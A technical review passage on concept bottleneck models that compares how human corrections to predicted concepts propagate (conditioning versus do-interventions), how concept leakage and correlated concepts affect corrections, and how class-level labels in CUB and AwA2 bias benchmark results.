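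Suppose that, given a photograph, the dry and rainy seasons are equally likely. The sprinkler is on with probability 0.8 in the dry season and 0.1 in the rainy season. Rain has probability 0.1 in the dry season and 0.6 in the rainy season.

| | Before | Someone turns the sprinkler on | Someone reports that the sprinkler is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a dry season | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
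| Probability of rain | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

When someone corrects a sprinkler that the model missed, the appropriate probabilities are in the last column, but a model that updates only downstream concepts leaves the probability of rain at 0.35. De Felice and colleagues nevertheless define a correction as a do-intervention that sets the concept to its true value.

C2BM keeps only the concepts that lead to the target. This is most harmful in diagnosis, because the concepts a doctor can check are often effects of the disease. In the Asia network, C2BM drops the x-ray result when the target is shortness of breath. If the target were lung cancer, it would keep only smoking, and a doctor couldn't improve the diagnosis by correcting the x-ray result.

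The same problem arises with birds, since a bird's species determines its colors and not the other way round. In their CUB experiment, De Felice and colleagues replaced species with an invented target called "survival", which they computed from other concepts using fixed rules.

The top-down test can't reveal what a downstream-only update loses. In a causal graph without hidden common causes, the probability of all the variables is a product with one factor per variable, $P(v_i \mid \text{pa}_i)$. Suppose a person has corrected a set of concepts $S$ that includes all the causes of its members. The factors for $S$ then multiply to $P(v_S)$, and dividing by them leaves

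$$P(v_{\text{rest}} \mid v_S) = \prod_{i \notin S} P(v_i \mid \text{pa}_i) = P\big(v_{\text{rest}} \mid do(v_S)\big).$$

Conditioning and a do-intervention therefore give the same answer. For example, once we know the season, the sprinkler's state gives no further information about rain. This condition always holds when a user corrects concepts from the top of the graph down, but usually fails when the user corrects a mistake noticed halfway down.

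The causal graph supports both kinds of update, so the problem is the update rule. *Medical idioms for clinical Bayesian network development* (2020) describes how such networks support both diagnostic reasoning, from effects back to causes, and reasoning about interventions. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013) combines observations and actions in one calculus, with separate notation for each. A concept model could likewise use conditioning for corrections and do-interventions for questions about treatment. C2BM's equations run only from parents to children, so it would need an additional method for conditioning, such as the importance sampling in the autoregressive CBM.

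### Computing an intervention with a circuit

The causal neural probabilistic circuit (CNPC), introduced in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, March 2026), can already perform both calculations. It combines a neural network with a circuit of sums and products. The network predicts each attribute from the image. An attribute is a group of mutually exclusive concepts, such as all the possible wing colors. The circuit represents a given causal graph, with probabilities estimated from labeled data.

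For the season $s$, the sprinkler $k$ and the rain $r$, the circuit computes

$$f = \sum_{s} P(s)\,\lambda_s \Big(\sum_{k} P(k \mid s)\,\lambda_k\Big)\Big(\sum_{r} P(r \mid s)\,\lambda_r\Big).$$

Each $\lambda$ is set to 1 if a value is compatible with the question and to 0 if not. With only "on" allowed for the sprinkler, the dry season contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the rainy season 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Conditioning therefore gives a dry season a probability of 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89. For a do-intervention, the circuit first replaces the sprinkler's probabilities, 0.8 and 0.1, with 1. Each season then contributes 0.5, so the probability of a dry season stays at 0.5.

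Both calculations are exact and take time proportional to the size of the circuit, although some graphs need an exponentially large circuit. CNPC uses the do-intervention for corrections.

The circuit on its own ignores the image, and the neural network on its own doesn't pass a correction on to other attributes. CNPC therefore multiplies their probabilities for every combination of attributes $a$:

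$$p(a \mid x, \text{correction}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{net}}(a \mid x)^{1-\alpha}\; p_{\text{circuit}}\big(a \mid do(a_S)\big)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $p_{\text{net}}$ is the network's prediction with the corrected values copied in, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the circuit gets. The model then averages the target's probability over all combinations of attributes.

One test uses pairs of handwritten digits, with their sum as the target. In 80% of pairs, the second digit is one higher than the first (with 0 following 9). Suppose a person corrects the first digit to 3, and the network gives probabilities for the second digit of 0.5 for 7, 0.1 for 4 and 0.05 for each of the others. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the combined probabilities are about 0.28 for 7 and 0.27 for 4. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the probability of 4 rises to 0.74.

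Chen and Zhao use this combination because they can't compute the exact result of a do-intervention for a given image. That would require images in which someone had forced the attribute to its new value, and they have none. Treating the correction as evidence would avoid this difficulty. Nobody forced the attribute in the original photograph, so ordinary labeled photographs are the right data for conditioning.

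The combination also has the side effect of changing predictions for attributes unrelated to the corrected one. CNPC predicts attributes with the neural network alone until the first correction, after which the circuit influences every attribute. Suppose the network gives an attribute a probability of 0.95, and half of all images have it. With $\alpha = 0.9$, correcting an unrelated attribute lowers that probability to 0.57, because the model now gives much less weight to the image.

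### Results on ordinary and shifted data

Chen and Zhao compared CNPC with a standard CBM, a CEM, an SCBM, C2BM and a version of their own model without the causal update. On ordinary test data, the models performed similarly. CNPC was the most accurate on the digit pairs after every number of corrections and slightly ahead on Asia and Sachs, while C2BM was slightly ahead on CelebA.

The gaps were much larger when the test images differed from the training images. Rotating the images by 180 degrees reduced attribute accuracy from over 92% to below 20% on the digit pairs, and from over 85% to about 50% on CelebA. CNPC's target accuracy was 23 points above the next best model's after one correction on the digits, and 24 points above after two corrections on CelebA. CNPC was also the most accurate after corrections when the researchers altered the images slightly to mislead the network, and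 when they reversed a color code that had identified the digits during training.

The rotation changed the images but not the relations between attributes. Once the first digit is known, always guessing that the second is the next digit up gives the right sum about 80% of the time. CNPC's accuracy on rotated images kept rising as $\alpha$ increased to 1, where the model does not use the image to predict the remaining attributes. The experiment shows that known relations are very useful when image recognition fails but the relations still hold.

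It doesn't show that do-interventions are better than conditioning. Chen and Zhao also corrected attributes from the top of the graph down, so conditioning in the same circuit would have produced the same predictions.

In the experiments that varied $\alpha$, 0.3 worked best on ordinary data, but Chen and Zhao set it to 0.9 for all the shifted data. In practice, a user would have to know that the images had changed before choosing the higher value. Chen and Zhao suggest adjusting $\alpha$ automatically with a detector for unusual images, but leave this to future work. The other models had no comparable setting for giving the image less weight, which may account for part of CNPC's lead.

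### The graph and labels both models need

Both models need a reliable causal graph, and such graphs are rare outside artificial benchmarks. CNPC takes the graph as given and assumes that it has no hidden common causes. It also assumes that no attribute is an effect of the target, so it can't be used to diagnose a disease from its symptoms. For CelebA, Chen and Zhao drew the graph by hand, with attributes such as smiling, high cheekbones, lipstick and attractiveness. There is no true graph to check it against, and Dominici and colleagues' two CelebA graphs differ in the direction of the edge between lipstick and attractiveness.

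People and language models both make mistakes about causes. *Causal Order* (2023) represents either one as an imperfect expert who gives a wrong answer about a pair of variables with probability $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1 and the mistakes were independent, an expert who judged 46 edges, the number in Alarm, would get them all right less than 1% of the time. Whether a few wrong edges matter depends on the question. In the hiring example, a single overlooked arrow from "attractive" to "should be hired" would invalidate the zero.

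Both models also need labels for every variable in the graph. C2BM's pipeline can create labels with an image-text model, but causal discovery may then connect concepts that the image-text model tends to confuse. If nobody has labeled a common cause of two concepts, the discovery algorithm may draw an arrow between them even though neither causes the other. De Felice and colleagues mention methods that allow for hidden causes as future work.

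These requirements are unavoidable for predicting the effect of a treatment, but mostly unnecessary for correcting mispredicted concepts. Park's latent class CBM also needs concept labels, but it can update both the causes and the effects of a corrected concept without a graph, because conditioning doesn't require knowing which concept causes which.

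## When learned dependencies mislead: leakage, changed correlations and class-level labels

Updates learned from concept labels are limited by the quality of those labels, and they suit new images only if the concepts are still correlated in the same way. Tests of these updates can also mislead, because correcting a concept changes more than that concept if the model's concept values carry extra information about the target.

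### What a correction can erase

As the label-free CBM showed, correcting a concept can make the prediction worse, because the correction can erase extra information stored in the concept's exact score. In a concept embedding model, the extra information is stored in vectors that the model still uses after the correction, so the prediction may barely change. In both cases, the intervention curve no longer measures how useful the corrected concept is.

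Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by leaving some properties off the concept list and checking whether the concept layer encoded them anyway. The images in one dataset, MPI3D, differ in seven controlled properties. The target was an object's shape, and the concepts included its color and size but not its horizontal position. The researchers kept only images in which the concepts and the horizontal position together determine the shape. In a second dataset, Shapes3D, they left out the colors of the floor and walls. For each omitted property $n$, they estimated

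$$\frac{H(n \mid c) - H(n \mid c, z)}{H(n)},$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty, $c$ contains the true concepts and $z$ the values in the model's concept layer. The result is zero if those values reveal nothing about $n$ beyond what the concepts do. The table gives this measure of leakage and the target accuracy, both in percent. Every concept model predicted all the concepts correctly on both datasets.

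| Model | MPI3D: leakage | MPI3D: target | Shapes3D: leakage | Shapes3D: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 | 100.0 | 45.5 | 100.0 |
| Standard CBM | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.1 | 100.0 |
| CEM | 43.2 | 100.0 | 15.8 | 100.0 |
| Energy-based CBM | 25.2 | 99.9 | 47.1 | 100.0 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 28.2 | 24.2 | 18.4 | 29.7 |
| Stochastic CBM | 24.3 | 24.2 | 21.8 | 29.7 |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 |

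The concepts alone seem to allow only about 25% accuracy on MPI3D and 30% on Shapes3D. The standard CBM gets almost everything right, so most of its accuracy must come from leakage.

The autoregressive and stochastic CBMs have about as much leakage in their internal scores, but their target predictors receive only zeros and ones. This is the main argument for hard bottlenecks, which work very well here but may work less well on real photographs. If a branch hides a bird's belly, a jointly trained hard model can still learn to predict whichever belly color best suits the species.

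The minimal CBM in the last row is Almudévar and colleagues' own model. An extra penalty pulls each score towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, which leaves little room for other information. With the weakest penalty, leakage on Shapes3D fell to 2.5% but target accuracy stayed at 100%, so a small amount of leakage can evidently be enough to predict the target.

In tests on CIFAR-10, CUB and AwA2, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the standard CBM's error, but the autoregressive and stochastic CBMs did not have this problem. Their advantage over a soft CBM is weak evidence that dependencies help, because the hard bottleneck could also explain it. A hard CBM without dependencies is a much better baseline.

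The minimal CBM has no mechanism for passing a correction on to other concepts, yet with a weak or medium penalty it responded to partial corrections better than the autoregressive and stochastic CBMs. Part of this lead may come from its higher accuracy before corrections, which on CIFAR-10 was 72.4% with the weak penalty, compared with 68.9% for the autoregressive CBM and 62.3% for the stochastic one.

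### Deliberately wrong corrections

If a model really uses its concepts, true values should improve its predictions and false values should make them worse. A model that gets the answer some other way will seem robust to false values, but only because it ignores them. Huang, Lai and Yue (2025, revised 2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, tested both directions on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA by replacing more and more of the predicted concepts with true values or with deliberately wrong ones. (Park's test with occasional wrong answers had a different purpose, which was to see how well models cope with human error.)

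They compared a standard CBM, a CEM and their own LDCBM, which is a standard CBM with an extra loss. This loss sorts the image network's filters (the units that detect visual patterns) into groups, so that filters in the same group respond to the same images.

True concept values helped the LDCBM almost as much as they helped the standard CBM, but on CUB they helped the CEM less. Wrong values hurt the LDCBM more than the CEM on all three datasets. On CUB, the CEM and LDCBM started with almost the same species accuracy (68.8% and 68.7%), so their starting points can't explain the difference between them. This difference suggests that the CEM relies less on the concept values that a person can change. Each result comes from a single training run.

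Huang and colleagues connect this responsiveness to true values to a score for how neatly the filters are organized by concept. The standard CBM doesn't fit that explanation well, because it scores lower than the LDCBM on all three datasets but responds at least as strongly.

Huang and colleagues also trained the models on CUB with only 10% of the concept labels. The LDCBM kept 92% of its species accuracy, the CEM 86% and the standard CBM 16%. They see this as more efficient use of labels. But a model that hardly needs concept labels to identify species may be identifying them without the concepts. Repeating the test with wrong values on these models would help distinguish the two explanations.

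None of the three models updates other concepts when one is corrected. In a model that does, one wrong value would make several other concept predictions worse, so a large drop in accuracy wouldn't show how much the target predictor relies on any one concept. Measuring that would require running the test with the updates switched off as well.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Corrections should be most valuable when an image is hard for the model but still clear to a person. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding black and white specks to test images, and by blurring, shrinking and rotating images.

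A standard CBM can recover completely from image noise, because once a person has corrected every concept, its target predictor receives the same input whether or not the image is noisy. In a post-hoc CBM with nine animal concepts, correcting all nine raised accuracy on noisy images from 14.2% to 73.8%, the same accuracy it reached on clean images.

A CEM recovers much less. Confirming a concept selects its "present" vector, but the model computes that vector from the noisy image, so the target predictor receives an unfamiliar vector even though the concept is correct. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

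Their alternative, MixCEM, gives each concept fixed vectors $\bar v_i^{+}$ and $\bar v_i^{-}$ for "present" and "absent", and adds image-specific parts $r_i^{+}$ and $r_i^{-}$:

$$v_i^{\pm} = \bar v_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

The entropy $H(\hat p_i)$ is 1 when the concept's predicted probability is 0.5 and close to 0 when the model is nearly certain. The vector keeps 92% of the image-specific part at a probability of 0.99 and none at 0.5. This works only if the model becomes less certain on unfamiliar images, so the researchers adjust its probabilities on held-out data after training.

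On noisy images with the nine animal concepts, MixCEM was up to about 48% more accurate than the CEM after corrections, and it kept the benefits of leakage on clean images. With only 22 of CUB's concepts, MixCEM identified 74.5% of birds before any correction, compared with 74.4% for the CEM and 56.5% for a standard CBM. Information from outside the concept list helps when the list is too short, as long as it doesn't block corrections.

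The paper also proposes a minimum standard that, after any set of corrections, a model should be at least as accurate as a predictor that receives only the corrected concepts. On noisy images, the CEM often falls below this standard. MixCEM usually meets it, though not on CIFAR-10.

The comparison doesn't include the autoregressive or stochastic CBM. The residual SCBM might have a similar weakness, because it computes its unnamed variables from the image.

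### Concepts that almost always appear together

Noise changes the images but not the relations between concepts. A different problem arises when concepts that occurred together in training no longer do. Even a CBM that predicts each concept separately can depend on these relations, because its image network may learn to recognize one concept from the visual features of another.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) gave an early example in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*. A model trained on CUB still predicted a black bill with high confidence after they removed the bill from the picture.

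For a controlled test, they generated images that each contained two to four objects, drawn from six possible shapes. In one training set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a sphere made of flat faces) always appeared together or not at all. They then tested the model on images where the two shapes appeared independently of each other. It recognized the torus with 99.5% accuracy and the icosphere with 43.1%.

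The second figure is close to what we would expect if both of the model's predictions were about whether the image contained a torus. If images with two, three and four different shapes were equally common, those predictions would be correct for the icosphere 44.4% of the time.

The model cannot learn to distinguish the two concepts if they are perfectly correlated. Accuracy on the icosphere also fell at weaker correlations, starting at about 0.9 with the full training set and lower with less training data. An ordinary test set does not reveal the problem because it has the same correlation as the training set.

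The damage could also spread to a third concept. When a cube always appeared with a torus, accuracy on cylinders fell to 77.2%, although cylinders were unrelated to either. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that cubes and cylinders share visual features that the model no longer learned.

One remedy is to give more weight in training to images that contain only one concept of a correlated pair. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. The remedy can't help if the training set has no such images.

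*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) shows mathematically that a predictor for "circular fruit" can have a low error while using only color, if red fruit in the dataset is nearly always circular and circular fruit is nearly always red.

A person's correction can expose this kind of shortcut. If a standard CBM has inferred the icosphere from the torus, correcting the torus doesn't fix the wrong prediction for the icosphere. A model with learned dependencies might make that prediction even more confident.

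### How one right correction can cause a wrong update

Suppose half the birds in the training photographs have a yellow crown, half have a yellow belly, and 90% of those with a yellow crown also have a yellow belly. The model is then used in a new region where only 20% of yellow-crowned birds have a yellow belly.

In one photograph from this region, the crown is hidden and the belly looks white, but not clearly. If both colors are equally common, a belly that looks like this is three times as likely to be white as yellow. The model therefore gives a yellow belly a probability of 0.25 and correctly predicts white.

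A person who knows the bird now correctly reports a yellow crown. The model combines its learned link with the evidence from the picture:

$$\frac{P(\text{yellow belly})}{P(\text{white belly})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{1}{3} = 3.$$

The probability of a yellow belly rises to 0.75, and the model's best guess becomes wrong. The new region's frequencies would give a probability of about 0.08. A standard CBM would have left the probability at 0.25, which is closer to the right answer.

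The uncertainty policy can make this problem worse. If the belly is completely hidden, its probability starts at 0.5, and the policy would soon select it for intervention. Correcting the crown raises that probability to 0.9, so the policy selects another concept instead and the mistake remains.

A learned link can be useful without being exactly right. A prediction about a hidden belly is commonly scored by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true color. Raising the probability of a yellow belly from 0.5 to 0.9 after seeing a yellow crown improves the average score if more than about 73% of yellow-crowned birds in the new region have yellow bellies. Below that, the update lowers the average score.

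An explicit link is also easier to repair than a shortcut inside an image network. Someone could count how often the two colors occur together in a few hundred labeled photographs from the new region and update the link without retraining the rest of the model.

There is little direct evidence on how often this problem arises. The experiments described above for the latent class CBM use test images with the same relations as the training images. The colored-digit test changed a relation, but a language model had already removed the misleading edge from the graph. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) describes a test on CUB in which noise levels were tied to groups of 20 species. The autoregressive CBM reached 71.1% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for a jointly trained standard CBM and 71.2% for a CEM. These results don't involve corrections, so the autoregressive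 CBM's dependencies had little chance to affect accuracy.

### When the concepts encode the species

In the usual version of CUB, all birds of a species share the same concept labels, so a photograph's labels are uncertain only if its species is uncertain.

Correcting concepts then amounts to ruling out species. Let $c_S(y)$ be the values that species $y$ has for the corrected concepts. If they all match the reported values $c_S$, the species remains possible, and otherwise its probability becomes zero:

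$$p(y \mid x, c_S) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, \mathbf{1}[c_S(y) = c_S]}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, \mathbf{1}[c_S(y') = c_S]}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a network gives four species probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the second and fourth have a yellow crown. Confirming the yellow crown changes their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. This calculation needs only an ordinary species classifier and a table with one row per species. The same table gives the exact probabilities of all the other concepts.

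Very few answers are needed to identify the species. Eight yes-or-no answers could identify any of the 200 species if each ruled out half of those remaining, since $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$. Real concepts divide the species less evenly. An answer about a feature that 10% of species have provides only 0.47 bits on average, so at least 17 such answers would be needed. But the photograph has already ruled out most species. If four equally likely species remain, two well-chosen answers are enough.

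This helps explain how five corrections could raise the latent class CBM's accuracy from 72.4% to 96.9%. The model's large lead on CUB shows that it uses corrections efficiently to tell species apart, which is useful if that is the task, but not that it has learned how features vary together among individual birds, because all birds of a species have the same labels.

Better concept predictions after a correction have the same limitation, because a model that identifies the species can fill in all the other labels. The CUB results above don't include the simple classifier with a table as a baseline, so it is hard to know how much a more elaborate model of dependencies adds.

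The program that stands in for a person also has an unrealistic advantage, because it reports the species' usual belly color even if a branch hides the belly. If a bird looks different from most of its species, a real person would report what they see, and the table would then rule out the correct species. This may be one reason wrong answers hurt the latent class CBM so much on CUB when it treated them as correct.

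Shared labels also affect the leakage tests. On CUB, Almudévar and colleagues kept concepts from 12 groups and left out the other 15. Their leakage measure was below 5% for every model, including the ordinary network. The 12 groups probably come close to identifying the species, and therefore the omitted concepts, so there was little additional information to leak, and the low figures don't show that the concept scores are free of leakage.

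### Datasets whose labels vary within a class

AwA2 has the same problem as CUB, since all animals of a species have the same 85 concept labels. There are 50 species, so about 5.6 bits are enough to identify an animal's species.

Several other datasets have separate labels for each example:

| Dataset | Labels vary within a class? | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, usual version | No | Concepts encode the species |
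| AwA2 | No | Concepts encode the species |
| CelebA | Yes | Researchers often construct the target from the attributes |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with CLIP labels | Yes | Labels contain CLIP's mistakes |
| Knee and chest x-rays | Yes | Few concepts |
| Synthetic data with correlated scores | Yes | Relations may be simpler than real ones |

In the CelebA task that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use, each class is a combination of eight facial attributes, six of which serve as concepts. Correcting all six therefore leaves at most four possible classes. The concepts vary from face to face, but their connection to the target is artificial.

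The CIFAR concept labels depend on how researchers turn CLIP's scores into zeros and ones. Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared the score for each phrase with the score for its negation. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that this method makes the labels very unbalanced, so a model can reach high concept accuracy without learning much. They split each concept's scores at the median instead. CLIP may also confuse two phrases, and a model can then learn a relation between the concepts that exists only in the labels.

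CUB itself could provide a better test if researchers used the original dataset's 312 attribute labels for each photograph without the majority vote. These labels would be noisier, but they could differ between two birds of the same species.

Class-level labels can't explain all the gains from modeling dependencies. Adding latent classes also improved Park's model on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where CLIP labels each image separately.

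Concepts also occur together for real reasons, especially in medicine. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports strong correlations among heart, lung, kidney and nervous-system concepts in patients tested for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Correcting related concepts together fixed more wrong diagnoses than correcting them one at a time. However, several corrections provide more information than one, whether or not the concepts are related. Comparing corrections to three related concepts with corrections to three unrelated but equally informative ones would show how much the correlation contributes.
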